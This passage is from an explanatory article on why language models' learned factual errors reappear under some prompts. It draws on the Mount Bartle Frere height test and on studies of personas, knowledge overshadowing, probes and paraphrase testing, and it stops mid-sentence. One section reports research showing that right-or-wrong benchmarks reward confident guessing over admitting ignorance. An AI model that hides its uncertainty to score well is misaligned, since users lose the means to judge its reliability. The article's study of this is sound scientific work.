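# Why errors learned by large neural networks reappear under some prompts and not others

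## What a learned error is and how a prompt brings it out

A learned error is a false or outdated claim that training has made a neural network likely to state under at least some prompts. A large language model, the kind of network behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, may answer a question correctly under nearly every wording people try but give a false or outdated answer under another. An error resurfaces when it appears after other prompts, or an attempted correction, had produced a different answer. A trigger is a prompt, or a feature of a prompt, that makes the error much more likely. Nearly all the evidence comes from language models, so claims about large neural networks in general go beyond it.

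### From a prompt to an answer

A language model consists mainly of weights, billions of numbers that training adjusts and that normally stay fixed afterwards. It processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The prompt is all the text the model receives before it answers: the user's question, earlier turns of the conversation, and any instructions or documents the operator has added. The model uses the prompt to compute how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next, which is called the next-token probability. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) explains that a separate layer on top of the model then picks one token. That token is added to the text, and the process repeats until the answer is complete.

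This loop produces likely words without looking up facts. Willison (2023) quotes the computer scientist Murray Shanahan, who explains that a user who enters the prompt "The first person to walk on the Moon was" is really asking which words are most likely to follow that sequence, given the statistics of a vast body of public text. "Neil Armstrong" is a good answer to that question and is also correct. Where the public text is divided or wrong, the likely answer may not be the true one.

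Sampling means drawing the next token at random according to the probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. If the model gives token *i* the score *z*, then at temperature *T* its probability is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

At a temperature of 1, the software picks each token according to the model's own probabilities. Lower temperatures make the most likely token even more likely to be picked, and at zero, by convention, the software always picks it. Some companies let outsiders see the probabilities. The sample code in OpenAI's *Using logprobs* has a temperature setting and an option that returns the logarithm of each output token's probability. A tester can then see how likely a wrong answer was, even when it did not appear.

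The network may hold knowledge that these output probabilities don't reflect. *Inside-Out*, a 2025 paper on factual knowledge in language models, defines a model as having "hidden knowledge" when some function of its intermediate computations ranks right answers above wrong ones more accurately than any function of its token probabilities does. A low probability for the right answer is therefore weak evidence that the answer is missing from the weights.

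### Learned errors and mistakes that resemble them

"Hallucination" has no agreed definition, but people usually use it for any false statement a chatbot makes without any sign of doubt. It has that meaning here, whether the model learned the claim or made it up on the spot. The term therefore covers several kinds of failure with different remedies, and a learned error is only one of them.

Some wrong answers are guesses. GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, completed a sentence about the height of an Australian mountain with "about 1,000 metres". The true figure is above 1,600 metres, and the round number suggests that the model had learned no specific height. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) observed that the original GPT-4 was unaware of its own ignorance and would always provide an answer. Repeated sampling often exposes a guess because the answers vary widely, whereas a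 learned error tends to come back as the same wrong value. The test is imperfect because a model can also give the same guess repeatedly.

Other mistakes come from the prompt. If a user pastes in a page with a wrong date, or a search tool retrieves one, the model may repeat that date even though it learned the right one in training. When asked again without the page, it normally gives the right date.

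A slip of reasoning is different again, since the model starts from correct facts and makes a mistake in working with them. A model makes such a slip if it correctly gives the mountain's height as 1,611 metres but converts it to 5,825 feet instead of 5,285. If it had written 5,322 feet, the mistake would probably be a learned error rather than bad arithmetic, because 5,322 feet is the mountain's old published height of 1,622 metres. Telling these cases apart takes some knowledge of which wrong answers were in circulation when the model was trained.

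### Where learned errors come from

The most obvious source of learned errors is falsehoods repeated in the training data. Common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and fiction that reads like fact all recur across the web, and training treats them the same way it treats statements from a textbook.

The minority version of a disputed fact survives training because the model's penalty is smallest when its probabilities match the shares in the training documents. Suppose that, after some stretch of text, a share *q* of the documents continue with the old figure and the rest with the new one. Training penalises the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual continuation. If the model gives the old figure probability *p*, the average penalty is −*q* log *p* − (1 − *q*) log(1 − *p*), which is smallest when *p* equals *q*. So a model that fits its data well should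 give the old figure a probability of roughly *q* rather than zero. The later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant changes these probabilities, so a chatbot's may not match the document shares.

Outdated facts follow this pattern closely. Companies publish a "knowledge cutoff" for their models, a date after which the training text stops. A model does not necessarily reflect the world as it stood on that date, because the text spans many years and includes old pages, and copies of old pages, alongside new ones. An outdated height for a mountain is harmless, but recommended drug doses and the parameters that a software library accepts also change.

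Digitisation faults, in which software misreads a printed page, can create claims or terms that no author meant, such as the nonsense phrase "vegetative electron microscopy". Planted text is deliberate. Somebody publishes false material where a company is likely to collect it for training, or a researcher adds it to the training data to study the result. The training data usually also contains the correct version of an outdated fact, but it may not contain a correction of a garbled phrase, at least at first, because people rarely correct a claim before someone has made it.

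### The height of Mount Bartle Frere

The blog post *How Outdated Information Hides in LLM Token Generation Probabilities and Creates Logical Inconsistencies* gives numbers from a small test that shows the mechanism. The *'GPT-4 nonfiction' directory*, a list of links on the writer Gwern's website, lists Simmons as the author and 2025 as the date. The post treats 14 January 2025 as a future date, so it most likely appeared in the first two weeks of that month.

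Mount Bartle Frere is the highest mountain in Queensland, Australia. For years the usual figure for its height was 1,622 metres. Simmons traced the record of an official 2016 survey, which used GPS equipment accurate to the centimetre and put the summit at 1,611 metres. Some government websites still showed the old figure more than eight years later. Reference pages still give different heights, and at least one gives both in the same article.

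Simmons gave several models the unfinished sentence "The height of Mount Bartle Frere, in metres, is" and looked at the token probabilities. The models split the number into "1", a comma, and a final group of three digits, so the choice between 1,611 and 1,622 depended on a single token. In GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, an older OpenAI model, "611" had a probability of 75.29% and "622" had 23.68%. In GPT-4o, the probabilities were 99.3% and 0.7%, with about 0.001% for all other tokens combined. Simmons then sent GPT-4o the same prompt 500 times at a temperature of 1. It answered 1,611 metres in 494 trials and 1,622 in the other 6. If the probability of 1,622 is 0.7%, it should appear 3.5 times on average in 500 trials, and six or more times in about one series out of seven, so the count is consistent with the reported probability.

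Simmons then put an irrelevant sentence in front of the prompt: "There is $1,622 in my bank account." This raised the probability of the outdated height from 0.7% to 67.9% and increased its odds relative to the new height about 300-fold. Given the same text, ChatGPT answered 1,622 metres and commented on the match with the bank balance.

Lowering the temperature would not have removed the error. At a temperature of 0.5, the formula above squares the odds, so the outdated height would appear about once in 20,000 answers under the plain prompt but in 82% of answers after the bank sentence. At a temperature of zero, the plain prompt would always yield the correct height, and the prompt with the bank sentence would always yield the wrong one. A tester who saw only the plain prompt at low temperature could reasonably conclude that the model no longer produced the old figure.

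In this part of the test, GPT-4o may simply have copied the number 1,622 from the prompt. A clean comparison needs equivalent prompts, which ask for the same fact in different words without hinting at the answer, and this prompt contained a very large hint. Simmons argues that a balance of 100,000 dollars would not have produced a mountain 100,000 metres high. That is surely right, but the post reports no such trial, and the number is so absurd that it would make a poor control anyway. A balance of 1,633 dollars would have been a better control, since that height is plausible and, as far as anyone knows, absent from the records. GPT-4o already ranked 1,622 far above every other wrong height before the bank balance was added to the prompt, so copying and a learned error probably both contributed to the answer.

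A test of Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model, avoided this flaw. Given the bank sentence, the model answered 1,611 metres and explained that a more recent survey had replaced the older figure of 1,622. Simmons then asked it to "Make a table of each Australian state/territory, area, and maximum elevation". The Queensland row listed Mount Bartle Frere at 1,622 metres. That request did not contain the number, so the model could not have copied it. The model gave the outdated figure even though, with the same weights, it had accurately explained the correction in response to the earlier prompt.

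Simmons did not know why the table had this effect but offered three guesses. The model might have learned the old height as a fact about Queensland, separately from what it had learned about the mountain. A table also calls for a bare number, which leaves the model no room to reason towards the answer. Or the figures in the other rows might have formed a pattern that made the old number more likely. The test cannot distinguish between these explanations. Simmons reported that the table request also brought out the old figure in a range of other models, but did not say how many or how often.

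More reasoning did not reliably remove the error. OpenAI's o1, which generates long intermediate text before it answers, still sometimes gave 1,622 metres. The reply that Simmons reproduced mentioned 1,611 as a variant found in some sources, then described 1,622 as the figure officially recognised by the Queensland Government.

These results come from one person's test of one fact, on models that their makers have since replaced. Only the plain GPT-4o prompt had a stated number of repetitions. The Gemini and o1 results are single replies, and the 67.9% is a probability returned by the API, with no count of answers to check it against. *Playing with Temperature and Top-p in Open AI's API*, an undated personal blog post, notes that these reported values sometimes vary noticeably between calls and recommends averaging them. Such variation would hardly explain a change from under 1% to over two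 thirds, but the exact figure is less reliable than its decimal place suggests.

A newer model that answers correctly may still retain the old height. GPT-5 mini wrote an article for LLMpedia, an encyclopedia written by language models, that gives the height as 1,611 metres. GPT-4o gave the same height 494 times out of 500.

### Three senses of "unpredictable"

People often call failures like these unpredictable, and the word runs together separate problems that call for different work.

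Random sampling is the most familiar source of unpredictability. The same prompt can yield different answers because the software draws tokens by chance, which is how GPT-4o came to give the old height 6 times in 500. Most draws in a long answer change little, but the one after "1," determined which height the model gave. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, a 2025 conference paper, examines whether generated text has such key points, where drawing again would lead to a very different result. Testers can mostly deal with this kind of unpredictability by running more trials. With a failure rate of 0.7%, twenty trials would all come out correct about 87% of the time, so a useful test needs several hundred.

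A model remains sensitive to wording even without random sampling. Changing the prompt changes the probabilities of the model's outputs, so two versions of a prompt may have stable answers that differ from each other. *LLMbench* (2026), a browser tool for close reading of model outputs, has separate modes for the two effects, "Stochastic Variation" for sampling and "Prompt Sensitivity" for wording. Repeating one prompt a thousand times gives a precise estimate of its failure rate but doesn't show how often the model fails when asked for a table.

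Even if a model always answered the same prompt the same way, a tester would still not know which prompts trigger an error. At a temperature of zero, Gemini 1.5 Pro might have put 1,622 in that table every time. The error would still have surprised anyone who had only asked for the mountain's height, because nothing in that question suggests trying a table of states. Simmons found the prompt but could not explain it afterwards. Repeating the original question does not make such an error predictable, and paraphrasing it helps only if one of the paraphrases happens to share the feature that sets the error off.

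## Theories of why the prompt decides, and evidence from inside the network

Simmons found a prompt that produced the old height of Mount Bartle Frere but could only guess why it worked. Researchers have offered several general explanations for errors of this kind, which differ on which prompts are likely to trigger them. Most of the evidence is behavioural, meaning that researchers change the prompt or the training text and record the answers. Fewer studies look inside the network for the right answer while the output is wrong.

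### The mixture account

Training text includes encyclopedias, forum arguments, old brochures and novels. To predict the next word well, a model has to pick up on which sort of text it is continuing, because the same question gets different answers in different places. The mixture account puts this into a formula:

$$P(\text{answer} \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_z P(z \mid \text{prompt})\, P(\text{answer} \mid z, \text{prompt})$$

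Here *z* is a type of text. The first factor is the weight the prompt puts on that type, and the second is how often text of that type would give the answer. The types are whatever distinctions the model learned because they helped it predict its training text. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, write much the same sum as an integral over what they call latent concepts.

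Suppose text comes only from careful sources, which give an outdated answer 1% of the time, and careless sources, which give it 90% of the time. If a prompt leads the model to assign a 5% probability to careless sources, the model gives the outdated answer with probability 0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.01, or about 5.5%. With the same model weights, a prompt that raises the probability of careless sources to 60% raises the chance of the error to 0.60 × 0.90 + 0.40 × 0.01, or about 54%.

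With greedy decoding (temperature zero), this difference of degree becomes absolute, so the first prompt always gives the right answer and the second always gives the wrong one. The answer changes when careless sources carry about 55% of the weight. Two prompts at 54% and 56% could look interchangeable to a reader and still give opposite answers on every run.

Bayes' rule describes how the wording sets these weights:

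$$\frac{P(\text{careless} \mid \text{prompt})}{P(\text{careful} \mid \text{prompt})} = \frac{P(\text{careless})}{P(\text{careful})} \times \frac{P(\text{prompt} \mid \text{careless})}{P(\text{prompt} \mid \text{careful})}$$

Moving from 5% to 60% means multiplying the odds by 28.5. Three independent features of the wording, each about three times as common in careless text as in careful text, would be enough. A user who drops the capital letters, adds an exclamation mark and opens with a joke may introduce three such features without changing the question.

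The same arithmetic applies to the mountain. GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct gave the old height a probability of 23.68%, which the bank sentence's 300-fold increase in the odds would raise to about 99%. The same increase would raise a wrong height that started at 0.001% to only 0.3%. A prompt can therefore bring out an error much more easily if training has already given that error an appreciable probability.

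However, a bank balance doesn't suggest that the source is careless, so the mixture account can explain this case only if its types include something like "text in which a number comes up twice". The account's main weakness is that anyone free to invent types after seeing the result can explain almost any result. It makes real predictions only if we can estimate the weights independently of the result.

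An answer about Mount Everest is also hard to explain if one type of text governs the whole answer. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) ranks training documents by their influence on a model's answers. For a question about the world's tallest mountain, the answer studied gave a height of 8,849 metres (29,029 feet), while the most influential document gave 8,848 metres (29,029 feet). The answer's two figures don't match, because 8,849 metres is about 29,032 feet and 29,029 feet is the older height. Perhaps some web page had already combined them, or perhaps the old and new values compete separately at each number.

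### A test of the formula

Bigelow and colleagues tested a version of the account quantitatively. They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, and five sets of 1,000 yes-or-no questions. Each set concerned a character trait or outlook, such as narcissism or the belief that life has no meaning. The prompt contained up to 128 example exchanges in which the assistant answered as a person with that trait would. The researchers measured the probability that the model's next answer would also fit the trait.

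Taking logarithms turns the multiplication in Bayes' rule into addition, so each example should add something to the log odds. The probability should then follow an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, then sharply around 50%, then levelling off. Bigelow and colleagues found this shape, with later examples adding less than earlier ones. They also shifted the curve sideways by adding a fixed vector to the network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a prompt. Their formula's predictions correlated at 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities for strengths of the added vector that were held out from the fit. This test was easier than predicting a new trait because it involved interpolating between curves already used in the fit.

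None of these traits is a factual claim, and an example of the desired answer is a much stronger hint than any equivalent prompt would contain, so probably only the shape of the curve carries over to learned errors. Adding 1 to the log odds raises the probability of an error from 50% to 73%, but from 0.7% to only 1.9%. If learned errors follow the same curve, trivial rewording should change how often an error near 50% appears, while an error at 0.7% should seem to be gone until several cues coincide.

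Recent work on irrelevant context partly fits this account. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, put irrelevant material in front of benchmark questions. Overall accuracy hardly changed, but individual predictions did, and even pseudo-words made of random characters could shift them markedly. Questions near the tipping point would behave this way, some going from right to wrong and others from wrong to right. But it's hard to see how random characters could indicate how careful their author is with facts. Some sensitivity to wording may be noise in how the network processes a prompt, rather than the result of an inference about the type of text.

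### Imitated falsehoods and truthful personas

An older explanation, which doesn't rely on types, is that models state falsehoods because they imitate people, who do the same. TruthfulQA, a test from 2021, asks questions that have common but false answers on the internet. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) reports that TruthfulQA's creators found larger models generally less truthful, which makes sense if a better imitator also picks up more misconceptions. A follow-up in 2022 found that the trend reversed beyond a certain size. On the imitation account, the topic triggers the error, so any question with a popular false answer should bring that answer out. This does little to explain why one wording brings it out and an equivalent one doesn't.

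Joshi and colleagues propose that models group their sources by reliability. Writers who are right about vaccines tend to be right about the climate too, and they share habits of style. A model can benefit from representing these writers as one truthful "persona" and unreliable writers as another. The prompt then indicates which persona is speaking, and the model answers as that persona would. This is a version of the mixture account that makes a specific claim about *z*, so it is easier to test.

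The first test used a probe, a small classifier trained to read a property from a network's activations. Joshi and colleagues gave TruthfulQA questions to Alpaca, an early instruction-following model, and recorded its activations before it began to answer. They labelled each answer as truthful or not, trained probes on half of the questions and tested them on the rest. The best probe predicted truthfulness with an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of about 65%. It did no better than chance on the instruction that preceded every question, and its score rose as the model processed more of the question.

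The paper concludes that the probe must have picked up on style or on false assumptions in the question, because the activations contained no information about the answer. That reasoning is doubtful, since a network may well have computed an answer by the end of the question. The same paper reports a small model that does this.

In another test, the researchers trained Alpaca further on truthful answers to some TruthfulQA questions, then tested it on TruthfulQA questions about unrelated topics. Its rate of truthful answers rose from 39% to 74%, according to an automatic judge. Training on untruthful answers lowered the rate to 10%. Training on ordinary trivia questions lowered it to 24%, so practice at answering questions does not explain the gain. Human judges found the same pattern at lower levels, with the rate rising from 32% to 58% after training on truthful answers.

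Truthful training helped less on a separate set of misconceptions, where it raised the score from 54% to 59%, with margins of error of about 10 points either way. Untruthful training lowered the score to 31%, so it seems easier to make a model careless across the board than to make it careful. The paper also notes that "no" is often the right answer in TruthfulQA, so part of the large gain there could come from a habit of saying no.

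If a prompt triggers an error by evoking a persona, it should trigger other errors too. For example, a prompt that brings out a mountain's old height by sounding careless should also bring out other outdated facts. The likely triggers would be sloppy writing and questions that presuppose something false.

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, extend the idea to chatbots. They propose that a model learns to simulate many characters in its first round of training, and that later training elicits and refines one of them, the Assistant. If that is right, the model may still be able to simulate the other characters, including any false claims they would make. Prompts that lead away from the Assistant, such as a request to continue an old forum thread, would then be a good way to find errors that the Assistant no longer states.

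### Common associations that override rarer ones

A model can also learn an error that no document contains. *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes models that combine true statements into false ones. When a prompt sets several conditions, a common one can override a rarer one. In an example from the follow-up paper, *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a model asked to name a famous singer in North Korea answered "Kim Jong Un" because "North Korea" had overridden "singer".

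The follow-up paper measures this with pairs of facts that share most of their wording. Take a popular fact with answer A and a rarer one with answer B. The relative error rate *R* is the probability of A on the rare prompt, where it is wrong, divided by the probability of A on the popular prompt, where it is right. The researchers trained models from scratch on artificial token sequences, so that they controlled exactly how often each fact appeared. They varied the popularity ratio *P* from 2:1 to 100:1 and found

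$$R(P) = \alpha \log \frac{P}{P_c}$$

where α and *P*<sub>c</sub> are constants fitted to the data. On this curve, going from 2:1 to 20:1 adds as much to the error rate as going from 5:1 to 50:1. The same form fitted the length of the prompt relative to the part that distinguishes the two facts. In "A famous singer in North Korea is", the paper counts one distinguishing token out of seven, which gives a relative length of 7.

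The law also fitted model size, and larger models made more of these errors. The paper's explanation is that larger models compress their data more aggressively and absorb rare facts into common patterns. But the models ranged from 160 million to 13 billion parameters, and the training text was deliberately meaningless. The law also can't hold without limit, because a logarithm keeps growing while *R*, a ratio of probabilities, has a ceiling. The reversal on TruthfulQA is another reason not to extend a curve like this to much larger models.

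This account predicts errors in prompts where one short word decides the answer and the rest is familiar. Style should matter less, and spelling out the deciding condition or repeating it should make the error less likely. Such prompts can also be identified in advance by masking a word and checking whether the next-token probabilities change. If masking "singer" barely changes them, the word was having almost no effect. The 2024 paper used signals of this kind to predict errors, with F1 scores of up to 82%. The 2025 paper used them to reduce the advantage of the dominant answer during generation, and reports factuality gains of 13.1% to 27.9% on three tests. A correction at that stage can work only if the network's probabilities still carry some trace of the rarer fact.

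### Rewarded guesses

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, start from facts that a model has barely seen. A birthday follows no pattern, so a model can't work it out from other birthdays. Their central result concerns the singleton rate, the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once. For a model trained on *N* examples, they prove that with probability of at least 99%

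$$\text{error rate} \ge \text{singleton rate} - \frac{2}{E} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

Here *E* is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, and δ measures the model's miscalibration, or how far its probabilities are from the actual frequencies. A birthday question has 364 wrong answers. If a perfectly calibrated model learns from 100 million examples and 20% are singletons, the bound is about 18%. The bound uses facts that appear once to estimate how common unseen facts are, and the unseen facts are the ones the model gets wrong.

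This applies to a model just after its first round of training. Later training could teach it to say "I don't know", and the second half of the paper explains why that often fails. Of ten widely used benchmarks the researchers examined, nine scored answers as simply right or wrong, and none gave full credit for admitting ignorance. Under right-or-wrong scoring, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while an honest "I don't know" earns nothing. The paper proposes announcing a confidence threshold *t* and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a mistake, which is nine points at a threshold of 90%. A guess that is right with probability *p* then earns *p* − (1 − *p*)*t*/(1 − *t*) points on average, which is positive only if *p* is greater than *t*.

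Kalai and colleagues assume in their theorems that the training text contains no errors. They discuss errors copied from the training text only in a short informal passage headed "Garbage in, Garbage out", where they note that later training reduces some of them, including common misconceptions. Their theory therefore explains invented facts much better than learned errors. The two kinds of error also typically look different when a question is repeated. DeepSeek-V3, asked three times for Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew, gave three different wrong dates. GPT-4o, by contrast, gave only two heights for Mount Bartle Frere in 500 trials, and both had been official figures.

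The argument about grading is still relevant to learned errors because it explains why models state them without expressing doubt. A model that assigns a 60% probability to one height and 40% to another does best on a right-or-wrong test by stating the first without qualification. On this account, the prompts that trigger errors would be those that leave no room for uncertainty, such as a form to fill in or an instruction to reply with one number.

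Each of these explanations could be true of some errors, and a tester might use the request for a table of Australian states to tell them apart. If the table causes the error by evoking careless sources, other outdated figures should appear in its other rows. If the model associates Queensland more strongly with the old figure than with the new one, a plain question about the state's maximum elevation should produce the old figure without any table. If the error occurs because the table requires a figure in every cell, allowing the model to write "unsure" should make the error less frequent. Simmons reports none of these comparisons, which would take an afternoon to run.

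### How a fact travels through the layers

Studying prompts and answers can only narrow down the explanations, because different internal processes may produce the same words. With open models, researchers can also examine the internal processes. A transformer, the usual design for a language model, keeps a list of numbers for each token and updates it through a stack of layers. Within a layer, attention moves information between tokens, and then a component called an MLP processes each token separately.

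Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2025), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, summarise earlier research on how language models recall simple facts, such as which country Tokyo is the capital of. The MLPs in the early and middle layers add attributes to the token that names the subject, "Tokyo". Information about the relation, "capital of", moves to the last token of the prompt. Attention in the later layers then moves the matching attribute to the last token, where the model produces its answer.

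Much of this evidence comes from causal tracing. The researcher runs a prompt, then runs it again with the subject's activations corrupted so that the right answer becomes unlikely. The researcher then restores the original activations at one token and layer at a time. If this brings the answer back, that location presumably matters for recall. In GPT-2 XL, the original study found that middle-layer MLPs played a decisive role at the last token of the subject.

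Saynova and colleagues noticed that this conclusion rested on 1,209 prompts that the model had completed correctly, and that a correct answer need not come from memory. A model can complete "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" because it knows about the author or only because it recognises a Swedish-sounding name. They judged that 510 of the prompts were likely to rely on such shortcuts, and that 365 concerned facts too obscure for the model to have memorised. They built separate sets of prompts for GPT-2 XL and two Llama 2 models. The shortcut prompts used invented people, about whom the models could have memorised nothing. The exact-recall prompts used only well-known facts that the model answered correctly across rewordings. Middle-layer MLPs mattered for exact recall, as before. For shortcuts and guesses, the critical activity was in late MLPs at the last token of the prompt.

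This helps tell guesses from memories, but every example of exact recall in these sets was correct, so they don't show whether a model recalls a memorised falsehood the same way as a memorised truth. It probably does, since training treats both alike. The sets also count an answer as recalled only if it ranks among the model's top three under at least five rewordings. An old height that the model had learned but produced under only one wording would therefore be classed as a guess.

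The survey *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) separates two kinds of failure by layer. In one, the lower layers supply too little knowledge about the subject. In the other, the knowledge is there, but attention in the higher layers extracts the wrong detail. The prompt's wording seems more likely to matter in the second kind, because the right detail is available.

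Timing within the network may also matter. A news article in Communications of the ACM, *Language Models Wrestle with Gaps in Understanding*, describes research by Mor Geva's group at Tel Aviv University on questions that chain two facts, such as who the mother of the singer of "Superstition" is. The models readily identified Stevie Wonder, but failed when that result came too late, with too few layers left to look up his mother. A request for Queensland's maximum elevation also chains two facts, which mountain is the state's highest and how high it is. A similar delay might explain the old figure in the table. But the table also named the mountain, and if the name came before the number, the model no longer needed the first step.

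### Right and wrong answers in the same network

To track a true and a false answer inside the same network, Joshi and colleagues trained a small transformer on equations by imaginary authors. Each operator had a true meaning and a false one, so the same symbol might stand for addition in one author's work and subtraction in another's. Some authors used the true meaning most of the time and others rarely did. The researchers then trained one probe to read the true answer from the network's last layer, just before it answered, and another to read the false one.

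Whichever author the prompt named, the probe for the true answer was right 92% to 100% of the time, and the probe for the false answer 79% to 96%. Control probes for the result of an unrelated operation reached about 46% and 25%. Joshi and colleagues conclude that the network computes both answers and then picks one according to the author. If a large model works in the same way, a prompt can bring out an error just by changing which answer the model picks, without supplying the error or damaging the correct fact. But this network had only four layers, and each prompt named its author outright, which makes the choice much easier than it would be in ordinary text.

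A larger model, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, shows a related conflict in tasks where a rule determines the answer. In *Identifying and Mitigating the Influence of the Prior Distribution*, Zhang, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) asked it to decode words in which every letter had moved one place along the alphabet. In one reply, the model worked through "jogjefm" letter by letter, correctly decoded i, n, f, i, d, e, l, and then wrote "infield". The correct answer, "infidel", is apparently a less likely sequence of tokens. When asked to count repeated letters, the model did well if the count was a common number, such as a multiple of ten, but scored 0% on most other counts.

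GPT-4 had shown the same tendency in *Embers of Autoregression* (2023). Its accuracy was 51% when the correct output was probable text and 13% when it was improbable. Newer models may do better on these puzzles, but the tendency to favour likely text comes from how language models learn.

To find out where this pull acts, Zhang and colleagues used the logit lens, which feeds activations from a middle layer straight into the network's final step, skipping the layers in between. This shows which tokens rank highest at that depth. They compared these rankings with the model's predictions from before it was given any coded text. Each layer's rankings correlated with those predictions either strongly or not at all.

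They then tried to weaken the pull toward common answers. Adding "do not rely on your prior knowledge" to the prompt considerably improved performance on some tasks. A small amount of further training on selected layers helped more consistently, even though none of the test answers had appeared in that training. The gain was much smaller on tasks such as multiplying three-digit numbers, where no answer is especially common in text. If the extra training had taught the model to do puzzles, multiplication should have improved by a similar amount. The network probably already had what it needed to decode and count, and the extra training let it use that ability to produce the answer.

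None of these tasks involves recalling a fact, but *Inside-Out*, the paper that defined hidden knowledge, tested factual recall. For 9% of its questions, a scoring method that reads the network's internal state ranked the correct answer above every wrong candidate, although the model had not produced that answer once in 1,000 attempts. This suggests that the probability of producing it was below about 0.3% per attempt. A tester who saw only those attempts would reasonably have concluded that the model hadn't learned the answer.

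The scorer had an easier task than the model because it judged a supplied answer instead of having to produce one. Similarly, people often recognise a name they couldn't recall. The result is good evidence that the network holds information about the answer, but it doesn't follow that some rewording of the prompt would make the model produce it.

### What probes and interventions leave open

A probe is a trained model, so it may have learned the task on its own. Zhang, Veselovsky and colleagues found that their probes predicted answers from Llama 3's activations with high accuracy when the examples were split at random, but accuracy fell to nearly zero when none of the test answers had appeared in the probe's training. The probes had apparently learned to connect patterns in the activations with particular answers, and had not found a general representation that would work for new ones. A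 factual probe trained with 1,611 as a label may likewise have learned only to connect certain patterns with that number.

The Communications of the ACM article describes an experiment by Charles Jin at MIT, who had trained a language model on programs for a simulated robot and a probe to read the robot's position from the model's internal states. When Jin changed the meanings of the robot's commands, the probe could not adapt, which suggests that it was reading the model's own record of the robot rather than computing the position itself. The article also reports a more discouraging result from Hadas Orgad and colleagues at the Technion in Israel. They built a probe that could recover correct answers from a model's internal states, but found that the telltale patterns varied with how the model had encoded the knowledge. A probe that detects one sort of mistake may therefore miss another.

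Interventions give stronger evidence because researchers change something and observe the effect. However, causal tracing shows only that restoring a certain state brings an answer back after a particular kind of damage. Other parts of the network might do the same job under another prompt. Further training alters the weights, so the model that then answers correctly differs somewhat from the one that made the error.

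Whether any of this amounts to the model "knowing" the right answer depends partly on what the word means. Ben Levinstein, a philosopher at the University of Illinois, asks in the same article whether it makes sense to say that ChatGPT "thought it was true". GPT-4o gives some probability to both 1,611, the correct height, and 1,622, the outdated one, and a good probe might find both in its activations. A tester would then know that both heights are available to the model, but not which one the next prompt will bring out.

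## Experiments that ask one question in many ways

A tester who cannot see inside a model can still ask it the same question in different words and compare the answers. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) reviewed 91 papers on hallucination from five leading conferences and found that only 41 had tested whether errors persisted when the prompt changed.

### Asking again after a wrong answer

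Kim and colleagues ran such a test on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, two fairly small open models from Meta and Google. They took short-answer factual questions from two public collections, TriviaQA and SimpleQA, and asked each model again the ones it had got wrong. A language model wrote up to 30 paraphrases of each question, and the researchers checked that none of them hinted at the answer. They combined the paraphrases with three instructions that each asked for only the answer, and with five decoding settings (rules for picking each token).

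Their labelling rule excludes any question that the model answers correctly in its original form. If the original answer is wrong but any of the other combinations produces the right one, the error is a semantic illusion. If no combination does, the label is "confabulation" when the model never expresses doubt and "expressed uncertainty" when it does so at least once. The term "semantic illusion" comes from psychology. People asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark readily answer "two", although they know the ark was Noah's.

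With ten paraphrases per question, the errors divided as follows:

| Instructions used | Semantic illusion | Confabulation | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three that ask only for the answer | 62% | 36% | 2% |
| The same three, plus one that allows "I don't know" | 64% | 4% | 32% |

Testing more paraphrases can only lower the confabulation share, because a single right answer permanently labels an error as a semantic illusion. Kim and colleagues therefore treat the share as an upper limit on the knowledge that prompting cannot reach. Labels based on ten paraphrases already agreed well with those based on all 30, at about 0.8 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Changing the decoding settings also had little effect on the labels. Llama's answers had identical wording only 34% of the time, but the labels agreed 85% of the time.

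That stability holds only for prompts like those tested. Thirty paraphrases of a question about the height of Mount Bartle Frere would probably not include the table request that triggered the old figure.

Lucky guesses can also satisfy the rule. Ten paraphrases, three instructions and five decoding settings make 150 combinations. A model that guessed correctly 2% of the time would have a 95% chance of at least one right answer in 150 independent attempts. Luck probably doesn't explain most of the semantic illusions, though, because in the median case Gemma was right on 17% of the 30 paraphrases and Llama on 13%, which is high for blind guesses at a name or a date. But these models gave a wrong answer to most rewordings, so a user who rephrased the question once would usually have got another error.

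Allowing "I don't know" moved most confabulations into the expressed uncertainty category, partly because the scoring rule ranks a single admission of doubt above any number of confident errors. If a model states a falsehood under the first three instructions and admits doubt only under the fourth, the question counts as expressed uncertainty. The 32% therefore shows that the models could express doubt when invited to, but not that they would have warned a user who hadn't invited it. This is consistent with Kalai and colleagues' argument that tests that reward guessing train models not to express doubt.

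The remaining 4% are errors the models stated confidently even when they were allowed to say they didn't know. Kim and colleagues tried seven published detection methods that rely on signs of uncertainty, and on average these missed half of these confabulations. The methods corrected about 2% of the confabulations, compared with 30% of semantic illusions.

### Stored facts that a question does not bring out

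A semantic illusion shows that the right answer was within reach, but a confabulation leaves open whether the model had ever stored it. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tried to separate the two possibilities with one test for encoding and another for recall. They extracted 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, wrote ten questions about each, and gave them to 13 models. Each model answered every question eight times at a temperature of 1, and another model graded the answers. If *g*(*q*) is the share of right answers to question *q*, the two definitions are

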